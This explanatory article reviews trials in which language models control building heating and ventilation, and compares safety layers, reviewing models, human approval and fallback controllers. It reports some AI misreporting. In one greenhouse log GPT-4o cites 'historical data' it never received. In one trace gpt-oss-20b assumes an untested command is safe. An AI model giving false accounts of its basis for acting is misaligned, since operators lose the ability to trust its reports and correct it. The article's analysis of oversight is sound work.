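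The fourth model, which used only a physical equation, was the least accurate. The equation leaves out heat loss through the walls and assumes that only the air stores heat. With the fan off and the heater at full power, it implies that the temperature rises by about 33 °C a minute. Adding a learned correction to the same equation produced one of the two most accurate models.

### A correlation of 0.9995 and the wrong choice

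TD3 includes a trained network, called a *critic*, that estimates the total future score of a command. The critic takes about 0.09 milliseconds per command, while a rollout takes roughly 9,500 times as long. Shioda and colleagues tested whether the critic could replace the rollouts.

The test covered 30 moments from three simulated days, at hourly intervals from 08:20 to 17:20. At each moment, gpt-oss-20b proposed 16 commands, and 470 commands remained in total after invalid replies and duplicates were removed. The critic's estimates had a correlation of 0.9995 with the rollout scores, yet it picked the best command at only 7 of the 30 moments. Random picks would have been right at about two, so the critic was better than chance but still unreliable. When it compared two commands for the same moment, it ranked them correctly 69% of the time.

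Both results can be true because the scores add up rewards until 18:00. A score at 08:20 covers almost ten hours and a score at 17:20 only 40 minutes, so scores differ greatly between moments. At any one moment they are close together, since the commands differ for only five minutes before TD3 takes over. These invented numbers show the effect:

| Time | Command | Rollout score | Critic's estimate |
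|---|---|---|---|
| 08:20 | A | 100.0 | 100.4 |
| 08:20 | B | 100.3 | 100.1 |
| 17:20 | A | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| 17:20 | B | 8.2 | 8.1 |

The correlation in this example is 0.99998, but both times the critic ranks A above B when B is better. In the real test, a correlation of 0.9995 leaves errors of about 3% of the overall spread in scores. Errors that small hardly matter when comparing morning with evening, but they can easily exceed the difference between two commands at 08:20.

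The critic also had to evaluate unfamiliar commands. It had learned mostly from TD3's own behaviour, and 77% of the language model's proposals lay further from that behaviour than 95% of a reference sample did. Shioda and colleagues do not claim that this caused the errors. The critic's wrong choices led to fairly small losses, about 0.39 points each, or 0.30 averaged over all 30 moments. Both figures are less than the reward for one minute with every zone at the ideal temperature, although the controller makes 120 decisions a day.

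A safety layer always compares commands for the same room at the same moment, so designers should test a fast predictor on that comparison. The slower method was also practical in this case, since sixteen rollouts would take about 14 seconds, while GPT-5 needed 45 seconds on average to write a single reply.

### Predicting the next reading

If a language model could predict the effect of its own commands, it might avoid bad ones before any outside check. In the five-minute prediction test mentioned earlier, Shioda and colleagues used 12 moments from the simulator. At each moment they made two versions of TD3's command, one with a single actuator moved down by a quarter of its range and one with it moved up by the same amount, and left the other six actuators unchanged. The models had to predict the temperature and carbon dioxide level in every zone five minutes after each version. A prediction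 counted as correct if it showed which version would give the higher reading, by more than 0.02 °C or 2 ppm.

GPT-5 correctly predicted the four scored effects in 37.2% to 97.7% of cases, depending on the effect. The smaller gpt-oss-20b was right in 0% to 2.1% of cases, and its average errors were larger than those from assuming no change. Both models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

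In 169 of gpt-oss-20b's 182 errors before the extra training, the model predicted no difference or one too small to count, rather than a difference in the wrong direction. In one case, opening the outdoor-air damper from about 15% to 42% lowered a zone's carbon dioxide by 63 ppm, but the model predicted 970.15 ppm for both positions. Predictions like these can't be used to check whether closing the damper will make the air stale.

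With time to reason, gpt-oss-20b did better, at 42% to 60%. Its carbon dioxide forecasts were then more accurate than assuming no change, with an average error of 17.4 ppm against 20 ppm, but its temperature forecasts were still no better than that assumption. The extra training did not consistently help, perhaps because a rollout score measures how good a command was overall but not what it did to each room. Shioda and colleagues suggest first training the model directly on next readings, but they have not yet tried this.

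The written reasoning shows the same weakness in predicting a command's effect. In one step, the trained gpt-oss-20b considered whether almost closing the outdoor-air damper would leave a zone too warm, then wrote, "But we don't have dynamic model. We'll assume it's okay." The zone was already above its comfort range, and the model also lowered the fan speed without estimating the resulting temperature. By contrast, before one of its decisions, GPT-5 forecast a zone temperature of 25.8 to 26.0 °C, and the simulated temperature five minutes later was 25.82 °C.

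Predicting a command's effect matters more when an agent plans further ahead. In *ThermoLLM*, the language model analyses the heat flows before it writes its 75-minute plan, but the code checks the plan only against fixed rules. A plan based on a wrong forecast would pass if its setpoints were in range.

### A second language model as reviewer

In some designs, another language model checks the command. Vyas and Mercangöz tested an earlier version of their refusal loop this way in *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*. Language models served as the operator, which proposed a command, the validator, which accepted or rejected it, and the reprompter, which helped to revise it. The 40-minute test used a small laboratory heater, which the system had to switch on below 25 °C and off above 27 °C.

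| Model | Commands that passed at once | After revision | Minutes outside 25–27 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.0% | 85.3% | 15.8 |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 96.1% | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 99.8% | 19.6 |

(The published counts for a fourth model, GPT-4o mini, do not add up.)

The review helped GPT-3.5, the weakest model, most. It rejected 169 of the model's 423 commands, and revision fixed 107 of those. A reviewer can catch mistakes such as switching the heater on at 28 °C just by applying the rule again. Ordinary code could do the same check with two comparisons, without ever misapplying the rule.

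Almost all of GPT-4o's commands followed the rule, but the temperature was outside the range for about half of the run (last column). The heater stays hot after it switches off, so turning it off above 27 °C is too late to prevent overshoot. GPT-4 also responded slowly, so each command stayed in force longer. The full design includes a simulator that could have predicted the overshoot, but in this test the validator checked commands only against the rule.

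Vyas and Mercangöz do not report how many wrong commands the validator accepted. That number depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the operator model gets 5% of commands wrong and the validator misses 10% of the wrong ones. If the misses are independent, 0.5% of all commands are wrong and still get through. But if half of the errors come from something both models share, such as a faulty reading in both prompts, the validator misses all of those and the figure rises to 2.75%. Using a different model as the validator may help with reasoning errors, but it won't correct a faulty reading.

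A language model that reviews another model's forecast can also make the same simplification of the physics, and it would then agree with a wrong forecast. In later work with two heaters, Vyas and Mercangöz compared a language model's temperature forecast with a proper solution of the heating equation. The forecast was 0.09 °C too high after three seconds and 3.31 °C too high after 30. Between those times the true temperature rose by about half a degree, but the model predicted a rise of 3.7 °C. In other examples, a model ignored heat loss or calculated the whole period in a single step.

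A reviewer that checks only an average temperature can also miss one heater, or one bedroom, getting too hot. In this later test, the temperature validator checked whether the average of the two heaters was moving towards the target. In one example, the model gave both heaters equal power even though one was already hotter, and the hotter one overheated.

The equipment keeps running during a review. On the real heaters, the models took an average of 34 seconds to settle on a command, compared with 12 seconds in a simulation that paused for them. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute much of the difference to the heaters continuing to warm during the review, which left the models with conflicting information. Expiry times help here too, because the scheme in *Physical AI* requires the program to check an expired command again before using it.

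### Translating a request into a proven controller

A language model can also stay out of the control loop and only translate a person's request into precise limits. Conventional software then builds a controller that provably stays within them. One method, *symbolic control*, divides the possible states into small cells, which for a single room might each cover half a degree. For every cell and every heater command, the software works out all the cells the room could reach next. It then deletes any cell from which no command is certain to keep the room within the remaining cells, and repeats this until there are none left to delete. From every remaining cell, the controller has a command that keeps the room within its limits, provided the model of the room is right.

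The number of cells grows quickly with the number of zones. Four zones, each with 20 levels of temperature and 20 of carbon dioxide, give 20⁸ cells, or about 26 billion. The method therefore suits a single room better than a whole office.

*LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the translation step, run at the University of Louvain, in which a simulated bicycle had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The researchers wrote 20 problems, each in three wordings, and compared three setups. In the first, GPT-4o solved the problem directly. In the second, it translated the problem into code for the control software. The third added another GPT-4o agent that checked the code against the request.

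| Method | Correct, of 60 wordings | Solved in at least one wording, of 20 | Solved in all three, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Translation and control software | 34 | 14 | 9 |
| The same, with a checker | 39 | 16 | 10 |

The paper's main result counts a problem as solved if at least one of its three wordings succeeded. By that measure, success rose from 20% (4 problems) to 80% (16 problems). Counted separately, 39 of the 60 wordings gave a correct result, which suggests that someone who makes a request once has a 65% chance of success. That is still a large improvement on 12%, and most of it came from leaving the calculation to the control software.

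The proof covers the limits the model wrote down, which may differ from what the person wanted. If someone asks for a nursery between 18 and 20 °C and the model writes 18 to 28 °C, the software will produce a controller that provably keeps the nursery below 28 °C. All the failures in the test were mistranslations like this, since the code always had valid syntax. The checker blocked most of them but missed a few. In longer exchanges, the first agent sometimes produced wrong code that the checker accepted, so Bayat and colleagues allowed only two rounds. In a building, fixed code could also compare the translated limits with the range an engineer has stored for that room.

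### Two checks in Google's data centres

Before language models could do this work, Google used predictions to control cooling in its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A 2016 version only made recommendations, which operators found too much work to carry out by hand. The 2018 version sent commands itself.

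Every five minutes, the program collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks running in the cloud predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The program dropped actions in which it had low confidence, then chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met the operators' safety rules. When the command reached the data centre, the local control system checked it again against its own rules.

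The second check doesn't depend on the cloud program working properly. If that program had an outdated list of limits, or something corrupted its command on the way, the local system could still refuse the command. Neither check would catch a violation of a limit missing from both lists. If the system broke a safety rule anyway, it moved smoothly to a neutral state, and operators could return to the ordinary on-site rules at any time.

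The energy saving grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months, even though DeepMind deliberately kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed. Gamble and Gao do not report how many commands each check rejected, so their account is better evidence that such a system can save energy than that both checks were necessary. Few buildings have thousands of sensors or a team of operators on hand.

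### When the forecast is wrong

Every prediction depends on a simulator, and language models have started to write simulators too. According to *A four-level executable validation protocol for evaluating LLM-generated topology specifications* (2026), earlier tests of generated building models replaced the heating and cooling system with idealised loads, and tests of fluid networks contained no such equipment. The paper's protocol runs each generated model and checks whether its behaviour is physically valid, because a model can run without errors and still be wrong. If the same language model writes both the simulator and the commands, it could misunderstand a valve the same way in both, and the simulation would not reveal the mistake.

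A rollout also starts from the latest readings. The stuck thermometer from the earlier example shows 19 °C, so the rollout forecasts 25.3 °C after two hours of heating. If the room is really at 27 °C, the same heating would bring it to 30.9 °C. Even when every sensor works, two rooms with identical readings could respond differently to the same command if nothing measures the temperature of their walls.

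An open window can make a dangerous command look safe. If it raises the room's heat loss from 50 to 200 watts per degree, the 1,500-watt heater can warm the room to only 17.5 °C. A model fitted to data from an afternoon with the window open would predict that the heater could safely stay on all night, but once somebody closes the window, the room starts warming towards 40 °C.

The safety layer can detect some of these faults by comparing each forecast with what happens next. If an hour of heating should have warmed the room by two degrees and the reading hasn't moved, then the sensor, the heater or the model is at fault, and the fallback controller should take over. The safety layer can make this comparison only after the command has begun, which is another reason to keep commands short.

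People are harder to predict. Shioda and colleagues gave their rollouts the actual weather and a known occupancy schedule, neither of which is available in advance in a real building. If 50 people come to a meeting in the classroom instead of the expected 25, carbon dioxide rises twice as fast as forecast when the fan is off. The right limit also depends on who is there, and the simulator doesn't have that information. Even if a forecast of 26 °C is accurate, that temperature could be acceptable for an office worker but too warm for a baby.

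## Trials of direct control in simulators and real rooms

A forecast can show that one command is safe, but a controller makes hundreds of decisions a week, and small errors in the same direction can add up to a stuffy office or a high electricity bill. Researchers have therefore let language models choose settings for days or weeks, mostly in simulators, and compared the results with those of ordinary controllers. In one trial in a real office, a model reportedly cut electricity use by almost half, although people entered its settings by hand.

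### Six winter weeks in a Yokohama office

*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that Mitsubishi Electric and the Matsuo Institute, a Tokyo company, ran in a 322-square-metre office in Yokohama. The trial lasted about six weeks, from 15 January to 9 February and from 26 February to 8 March 2024. An average of 18.6 people worked there each day, and seven heating and cooling units served the one large room.

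Every two hours, a program gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the room temperatures, the weather, people's comfort votes, the day's earlier settings and an estimate of each unit's electricity use. The prompt allowed setpoints from 18 to 26 °C, and the model could also switch a unit off. The program queried the model ten times and took the most common answer. Staff then checked the settings and entered them manually. Like Google's 2016 data-centre system, the model therefore only gave advice, and staff could reject any setting. Sawada and colleagues do not report how often they did, so the results cannot be attributed to the model alone.

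In another condition, the prompt also included a description of an overhead map that showed where people were sitting and which areas were warm.

| Condition | Electricity per day | Saving | Improvement in comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed setting of 23 °C | About 82 kWh | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 42.9 kWh | 47.9% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4 with the map | About 54 kWh | 35.0% | 25.9% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the reported savings.)

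The fixed setting was the office's normal one for winter, so the saving was real for that tenant. But it was an easy baseline to beat, because anyone could have turned the thermostats down without a model. In the published examples, GPT-4 chose 19 or 20 °C and switched units off once people reported that they were comfortable.

Turning the heating down saves a lot in an office because people, computers and sunshine already supply much of the heat. Suppose these sources keep the room 10 °C warmer than outdoors. At the trial's average outdoor temperature of 8.4 °C, they would warm it to 18.4 °C. The heating would then have to add 4.6 °C to reach 23 °C but only 2.6 °C to reach 21 °C, about 43% less heat. A fixed setting of 21 °C, which Sawada and colleagues did not test, might therefore have achieved much of the saving.

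The baseline also seems to have run for very few days. GPT-4 worked without the map on 13 days, and use averaged 54.1 kWh a day over the whole trial. If that average covers every day, the fixed setting ran on only about five days. Adjusting for outdoor temperature and the number of people raised the saving from 39.5 to 49.5 kWh a day, so mild weather probably does not explain it. But with so few baseline days, one unusual day could change either figure considerably.

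The comfort result also has a weakness, because it reflects only the people who voted. They voted on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), and the score measured how far the votes were from zero, so cold and hot votes did not cancel. Few people voted early in the morning, when the office was probably coldest, and some areas had few votes all day. Without the map, GPT-4 had no other sign that an area was occupied, so it could switch off the heating for people who had not voted. That would save electricity without worsening the comfort score, which may partly explain why the version with the map used 11 kWh more a day.

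Even with the map, one area's unit stayed off at 17 °C, below both the 18 °C minimum in the prompt and WHO's minimum for homes, until somebody voted that it was cold. The voters may not have been impartial, because two of the authors work at Mitsubishi Electric's DX Innovation Center, whose members are all thanked in the paper for taking part. The paper reports no carbon dioxide or other air-quality results.

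### Less electricity and less fresh air

Shioda and colleagues did measure air quality, in the simulated four-zone Tokyo office described earlier. They compared five controllers over five weekdays, from 28 July to 1 August 2025, with the same weather and occupancy. The baseline combined PI loops with rules adapted from Guideline 36 for duct pressure and supply-air temperature.

| Controller | Electricity | Outdoor air | Time at 25–27 °C | Time at or below 1,000 ppm CO2 | Highest CO2 |
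|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline 36 baseline | 417 kWh | 69.4 tonnes | 90.1% | 97.3% | 1,083 ppm |
| TD3 | 399 kWh | 73.5 tonnes | 97.6% | 99.98% | 1,007 ppm |
| GPT-5, first run | 388 kWh | 64.0 tonnes | 97.4% | 95.0% | 1,033 ppm |
| gpt-oss-20b | 441 kWh | 72.1 tonnes | 83.0% | 88.2% | 1,201 ppm |
| gpt-oss-20b after extra training | 444 kWh | 71.8 tonnes | 79.8% | 87.5% | 1,180 ppm |

Over three runs, GPT-5 used 6.8% to 7.4% less electricity than the baseline and met the carbon dioxide limit 92.7% to 95.0% of the time. It held temperatures better than the baseline in every run. The small model that could run on site was worse than the baseline on almost every measure.

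GPT-5 saved electricity partly by bringing in less outdoor air, which the equipment has to cool and dry in a Tokyo summer. At 33 °C and 55% relative humidity, each kilogram of outdoor air holds about 22 kilojoules more heat, including the heat in its moisture, than room air at 26 °C and the same relative humidity. GPT-5 took in 5.4 tonnes less outdoor air than the baseline, which at those conditions saves about 33 kWh of cooling. The simulated chiller supplies four units of cooling for each unit of electricity, so the electricity saved is about 8 kWh, a little over a quarter of GPT-5's total saving of 29 kWh. This is a rough estimate, because Shioda and colleagues did not separate the effect of outdoor air from other effects.

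Less outdoor air leaves more carbon dioxide in the rooms. As in the earlier classroom, the indoor level settles above the outdoor level by an amount inversely proportional to the outdoor airflow. The simulator sets the outdoor level at 420 ppm, so a room at 950 ppm is 530 ppm above it. With GPT-5's average reduction of 7.8% in outdoor air, the difference grows to about 575 ppm and the room settles at 995 ppm, which removes nearly all the margin below the limit.

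Much of the rest came from moving less air and making it colder. Fan electricity fell from 68.3 to 42.7 kWh, while electricity for the pump that sends chilled water to the coil rose from 15.3 to 28.5 kWh. This saves energy overall because a fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so running it 10% slower cuts its power by about 27%. The supply of fresh air need not fall if the outdoor-air damper opens further.

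GPT-5's prompt told it to minimise outdoor air, keep carbon dioxide at or below 1,000 ppm and never exceed 1,050 ppm. Shioda and colleagues added the 1,050 ppm limit after early runs in which GPT-5, given only the 1,000 ppm target, kept the level near 900 ppm. The new wording probably encouraged it to let the level rise closer to 1,000 ppm. The baseline aimed for 950 ppm. Comparisons of controllers' energy use should give them all the same air-quality target, because a controller with a looser target may use less energy for that reason alone.

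In the first run, GPT-5's breaches lasted about ten zone-hours out of 200 and averaged 5 ppm above the limit. The baseline's lasted about half as long but averaged 23 ppm above it. Most of the baseline's excess came on the last day, which was cooler and more humid. That day, the baseline overcooled the office to 23.2 °C and let one zone become stuffy. With that day excluded, GPT-5 still saved 6.3%, but its total excess was slightly larger than the baseline's.

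An excess of 5 ppm is harmless in itself, but so small a margin below 1,000 ppm is dangerous if the sensors are inaccurate. Half of the simulated readings under GPT-5 were above 941 ppm, so if the sensors read 60 ppm too low and the controller behaved the same way, the true level would exceed 1,000 ppm about half the time. Under TD3, it would do so only slightly more than 5% of the time.

TD3 used 4.5% less electricity than the baseline while bringing in 5.9% more outdoor air, so saving electricity does not require less fresh air. On the day the paper shows in detail, TD3 kept at least one damper almost fully open, which reduced the resistance on the fan, and slowed the fan as the load fell towards evening. But TD3 had a large advantage because it had trained for 10,000 episodes in the same simulator with the previous July's weather. A real building would differ from its simulator in ways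 this test does not measure.

GPT-5 had no such training, which makes its result impressive. However, its prompt included useful advice to keep one damper fully open, and an explanation that extra water flow usually costs less than extra fan speed. Shioda and colleagues did not test how much this advice contributed. An engineer could write some of it into the rules of an ordinary controller.

### Five-step plans in six simulated weeks

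The Tokyo test covered one summer week, while *ThermoLLM* covers a week in January and another in June in each of Chicago, New York and Arizona. OpenAI's GPT Sol-6 writes the 75-minute plans described earlier, each with five 15-minute steps. The prompt includes the previous ten steps and a description of how the zones, sensors and equipment connect.

This table gives the share of readings taken during occupancy that fell outside the usual comfort range. The trained controller, PPO, learned by trial and error separately for each city and season.

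| Simulated week | Fixed rules | Trained controller | ThermoLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, January | 62.0% | 31.4% | 5.4% |
| Chicago, June | 18.2% | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| New York, January | 56.7% | 32.1% | 5.9% |
| New York, June | 19.8% | 24.0% | 20.8% |
| Arizona, January | 21.5% | 15.5% | 9.1% |
| Arizona, June | 8.0% | 10.9% | 9.7% |

ThermoLLM beat the fixed rules by a wide margin in January, but those rules were easy to beat. In Chicago they kept the office on average at the cool edge of the comfort range, so any slight drop in temperature counted as a violation. A somewhat higher heating setpoint would probably have prevented many of these violations. In June the fixed rules kept the office slightly more comfortable than ThermoLLM did in all three cities, though they used the most energy. The comparison with the trained controller is stronger evidence for ThermoLLM, which used less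 energy and kept the office more comfortable in five of the six weeks. In the other week, January in Chicago, the trained controller used less energy but kept the office much less comfortable.

The fallback rules acted about once every two weeks, too rarely to affect these averages much. The paper reports no version that plans only a single step, so it is unclear whether planning further ahead helped.

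The comfort formula in this trial assumes a fixed humidity and walls at the same temperature as the air, so it would not account for the chill from a large window in a Chicago January. The model does not control ventilation, and the paper gives no carbon dioxide results.

### Three ways to run a small greenhouse

Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, tested whether a controller does better with more information. They used real equipment, the miniature greenhouse described earlier, this time with a live plant inside. GPT-4o set the heater's power and switched the fan on or off to follow a changing target temperature. In one version it had only the prompt, in another it could search a database of earlier experiments, and in a third it could try settings on a prediction model first.

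All three could follow the target. The version with the database and one of those with a prediction model had the smallest average errors, but the errors with the prompt alone were not much larger. When the researchers asked the model to use the fan as little as possible, fan use fell in every version. The versions with prediction models then followed the target less closely whenever the target dropped, because the fan is the main way to cool the box. The paper includes no conventional controller as a baseline, and its text does not state how long the runs lasted.

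The logs are more informative than the averages. In one case the greenhouse was at 28.4 °C, the target was 31 °C and the air outside was 22.6 °C. GPT-4o looked up the dates of an earlier experiment, but its query for the readings failed. It still set the heater to 75% and turned on the fan, which would draw in cooler air, and it cited "historical data" that it had never received. Rasheed and colleagues recommend that the program take no action unless the search has returned at least one row, which ordinary code can check easily.

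Another case, which they present as a success, contains a different mistake. The target was 30 °C, and the prediction model gave these results with the fan off:

| Heater power | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|
| 0% | 26.80 °C |
| 50% | 28.43 °C |
| 80% | 28.93 °C |
| 100% | 30.08 °C |

GPT-4o chose 80% power, which the logged summary wrongly listed as the setting that came closest to 30 °C. The predicted temperature at full power was a full degree closer. The model's stated reason was that full power could overshoot, but the predicted overshoot was only 0.08 °C. Code that subtracts each prediction from the target would have found the closest setting every time, and the designer can add a penalty for overshoot if needed.

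The predictions were uncertain. For the same starting temperature, target and outside air, a second model predicted that full power would heat the box to only 28.97 °C. It also predicted that the box would warm from 27 to 27.6 °C with the heater off, even though the outside air was at 23 °C. Another heat source, such as the lamps, may have been warming the box, but a program should flag a forecast like this before relying on it.

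### Missing results

The four trials differ in how much they report about the events that matter most for safety.

| | Office | Tokyo simulator, GPT-5 | ThermoLLM | Greenhouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected or changed commands | No count of staff changes | No count for GPT-5 | Fallback in about 0.07% of decisions | No count |
| Worst conditions | Charts for selected days | Highest CO2 level | No maximum or minimum temperature | Charts and average errors |
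| Faulty sensors | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Loss of the network | Not tested | All replies arrived in time | No failed calls | Not tested |
| Repeated runs | Ten answers per decision, one trial | Three runs | Five runs of one week | No repeats reported |

By comparison, Joo and Kim counted every refused command on the Korean plant and gave the reasons.

Comfort percentages give little information about the worst conditions. If 10% of readings fall outside the comfort range, every zone may have been slightly too warm for an hour a day, or one zone may have been unbearable all afternoon. Degree-hours and the highest temperature in each zone would distinguish these cases. Shioda and colleagues come closest to this by reporting the total size and duration of the breaches and the highest carbon dioxide level.

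None of the trials tested a faulty sensor, though this would be simple in a simulator. A researcher could freeze one thermometer at 24 °C at noon, run the rest of the day and record the true temperature in that room. A controller might detect the fault if it compares readings from neighbouring zones. The researcher could also cut the connection to the model for an hour, since the trial with GPT-5 did not show what happens when a reply arrives too late. The slowest reply took 94 seconds, well within the five minutes between decisions.

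Average results can hide differences between repeated runs. GPT-5's total electricity use varied by less than 1% across its three runs, but the pump used between 23 and 36 kWh and the fan between 35 and 47 kWh. The model apparently reached almost the same total in different ways, which would make it harder for an operator to supervise, because unusual pump use might indicate a fault or merely a different control strategy. In five repeats of the June week in Arizona, ThermoLLM's energy use averaged 305 kWh, with a standard deviation of 0.3 kWh. DARLIN, another language-model controller that bases its decisions on retrieved research papers, had a standard deviation of 36 kWh in the same test.

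The office trial needed ten answers per decision because GPT-4's individual answers were unreliable. In an early test, Sawada and colleagues gave the model four imaginary rooms at 19, 23, 25 and 20 °C and asked how much to cool each one towards 22 °C. It called for more cooling in the room at 19 °C than in the one at 23 °C. Only about 30% of attempts ranked the rooms consistently.

In later tests, asking a model to justify its settings from the data made single answers steadier. With that instruction, one answer from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was within 0.5 °C of the average of ten ordinary answers more than 90% of the time. This measures agreement between answers, not whether they are right, since a model that always chose 17 °C would agree with itself perfectly even when that setting was wrong.

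### Writing the controller beforehand

A language model can design a controller that then runs without it, which avoids the variation between replies. *AutoControl* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to design controllers for three simulated buildings. One GPT-4o agent reads a structured description of the building's sensors and equipment and explains each point in plain language. A second agent chooses which temperature command to control and writes the Python code for a PI controller, with initial values for its two settings. A search algorithm then tests up to 15 pairs of settings in each of ten rounds and keeps the best, after which the controller runs on arithmetic alone.

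In a simulated week, the finished controller deviated from a 22.5 °C target by an average of 0.11 °C in a room with a fan and coils, and 0.05 °C in a room with a radiator. The platform's own controller deviated by an average of 2.1 and 1.8 °C. This comparison overstates the improvement because, in the room with the fan, the platform's controller deliberately let the temperature drift between 21 and 24 °C when people were present and between 15 and 30 °C when they were not, which normally saves energy. Thermal discomfort, a fairer measure, fell from 3.3 to 0.6 degree-hours in the room with the fan, but only from 2.8 to 2.6 in the room with the radiator, where a conventional predictive controller did slightly better at 2.5.

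The overall average error was 0.32 °C, which implies an error of about 0.8 °C for the third building, a two-zone apartment. The method may be less precise with several zones, but one case is not enough to establish a trend.

The generated code also needs checking. GPT-4o's instructions are to control one variable and give all the others "reasonable fixed values", which could include the fan speed. If that speed were low, the room could stay at 22.5 °C while the air became stale. The tuned controller for the room with the fan also relies almost entirely on accumulated error, so an engineer should test it for the restart overshoot described earlier. Engineers need to check the code only once, before it is installed, whereas a model that controls the equipment directly can make a new mistake with any decision.

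The method also needs building descriptions, which Hu and colleagues had to prepare themselves because the test platform did not supply them. Real buildings often have incomplete records. The tuning needs a simulator as well, because 150 one-day trials would take about five months in the real building.

Running costs are another reason to keep the model out of the control loop. GPT-5 cost about $22 for the five days in the Tokyo simulator and saved 29 kWh. That is roughly 78 cents per kilowatt-hour saved, several times a typical electricity price. ThermoLLM cost about $13 a week. In the June week in Arizona, all the heating and cooling used 305 kWh, which would cost about $46 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. This objection may not last, because model prices have been falling and one reply could control a much larger building for about the same cost.

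Holding a temperature therefore does not require a language model. Conventional methods can also save energy in real offices. Sawada and colleagues cite a two-month trial in which model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best plan from a mathematical model of the building, cut heating and cooling energy by 40%. This method needs a good model of the building, though, and a poor one is probably why it did badly in AutoControl's room with the fan.

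A language model is more clearly useful when information arrives in words, such as a complaint about a draught or a note that a meeting has moved. It could turn the message into a new setpoint or schedule and leave the minute-by-minute control to ordinary code. None of these trials compares that arrangement with a model that makes every decision. The Tokyo simulator would be a good place to do so. GPT-5 could write a controller on the first morning, and the trial could compare that controller with GPT-5's direct control over the rest of the week.

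## Human approval, official guidance and products in use

Staff in the Yokohama office entered GPT-4's settings by hand and could reject any of them. In the Tokyo simulator, GPT-5's commands went directly to the dampers and the fan. Neubauer and colleagues sort such arrangements into four levels, based on who makes the final decision and the possible consequences of a mistake.

| Level | What the model does | What a person does | Example |
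|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends an action | Decides and acts | A setpoint that staff enter by hand |
| Reviewed work | Writes code, a report or settings | Checks them before use | A controller program |
| Low-risk commands | Changes something directly | Gives no prior approval | A comfort setpoint |
| High-risk commands | Acts with direct safety consequences | Gives no prior approval | Emergency ventilation or boiler shutdown |

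A command that is low-risk in an office can be high-risk in a nursery, so a designer has to assign both the risk level and the permitted range for each room and its current use.

### No study ready for adoption

None of the 66 studies met Neubauer and colleagues' standard for "ready-now", which requires sustained or repeated use in normal operation under human oversight. They rated three as near-term and 63 as research-only. Two of the near-term papers describe the Yokohama trial, and the third describes software that organises documents from 13 buildings and sends no commands. Some of the review's authors disclose that they also worked on this software.

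This standard is strict for such a new technology, so the result mainly shows that evidence is missing, and readers can infer little from it about how often the systems would fail. One person made all the ratings, and some required judgement. The team published the rating for each study so that others can check it.

The evidence on control is especially thin. Of the 15 control studies, 12 used only simulation, two reported the Yokohama trial, and one analysed past data from a real commercial system. One of the 12 is labelled a field study of a hospital's chillers, but the controller was tested in a simulation fitted to the plant. Four studies in the whole review let a model issue low-risk commands without approval. At least three of these did so only in simulation, and none of the four includes a formal safety analysis. No study let a model issue high-risk commands.

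In their review, Neubauer and colleagues found no coded limits in the control prototypes published up to March 2026. Joo and Kim's trial on the Korean plant, published a month after the review, has a coded safety layer.

For any use of a language model in building operations, Neubauer and colleagues recommend at least these six measures:

- trusted documents, equipment data or logs that the model consults for its answers
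- human review before anyone carries out an output that affects safety
- safety limits in fixed code outside the model
- a fallback controller or operator override that works when the model is unavailable
- a log of prompts, sources, outputs and overrides
- tests of the specific task on real building data before deployment

The Korean trial had coded limits and a log, but accepted commands went to the equipment without a person approving each one. That would depart from the list if a humidity setpoint in a test chamber affects safety, which it probably doesn't. It is harder to judge whether a bedroom heater's setpoint affects safety.

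### The case for letting the agent act

Approving every command takes a lot of time when an agent acts often. An agent that acts every five minutes makes 288 requests a day. If an operator spends 20 seconds on each, one building takes 96 minutes a day and ten buildings take 16 hours. At one request every two hours, as in Yokohama, ten buildings would take only 40 minutes a day, so approval is practical for infrequent decisions. Google's operators found that carrying out recommendations by hand was too much work.

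Waiting for approval can also do harm. If an agent asks to restart the fan in the earlier classroom and the operator takes ten minutes to answer, the carbon dioxide level rises by another 375 ppm. By then, the readings behind the request are also ten minutes old.

Like a check on a single command, human approval can miss a large increase made in small steps, since each step may look reasonable, especially if different people approve them on different shifts. If fixed code already limits the total change, requiring approval for small, reversible changes may add little protection.

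### The case for approval, and where it fails

A person may know things that no sensor detects, for example that a meeting room is being used as a sickroom for the afternoon. People can also recognise mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for. Human approval is especially valuable when an agent is new to a building, because its operators don't yet know what it gets wrong.

The advantages of human approval depend on the operator paying attention, which is hard when almost every request is fine. Suppose an agent makes 96 requests a day and 1% are wrong, or about one a day. An operator who catches 90% of the wrong ones lets one through roughly every ten days. An inattentive operator who catches only 30% lets through about two every three days. Someone who approves everything without looking would still be right 99% of the time, and might not notice the problem for weeks.

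No one appears to have published a measurement of how often operators approve a building agent's bad commands. The nearest evidence concerns alarms in the security and access-control system at Nvidia's headquarters. Honeywell's technology chief, Suresh Venkatarayalu, says in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that 90% to 95% of them were false. Eight or nine people per shift cleared them. This shows how much work frequent false alarms can create, but Venkatarayalu gave no figure for real alarms that staff dismissed by mistake.

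The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. They add that people who rely on AI may miss whatever it misses, and may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. These are expert judgements, and the agencies give no error rates.

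A building owner could measure how often operators catch wrong commands by mixing harmless test requests with the real ones. The program would ask an operator to approve a clearly wrong command, then discard it whatever the answer. If the operator caught 18 of 20, the true catch rate would probably be between 68% and 99%. That range is wide, but it would distinguish a careful operator from one who approves everything.

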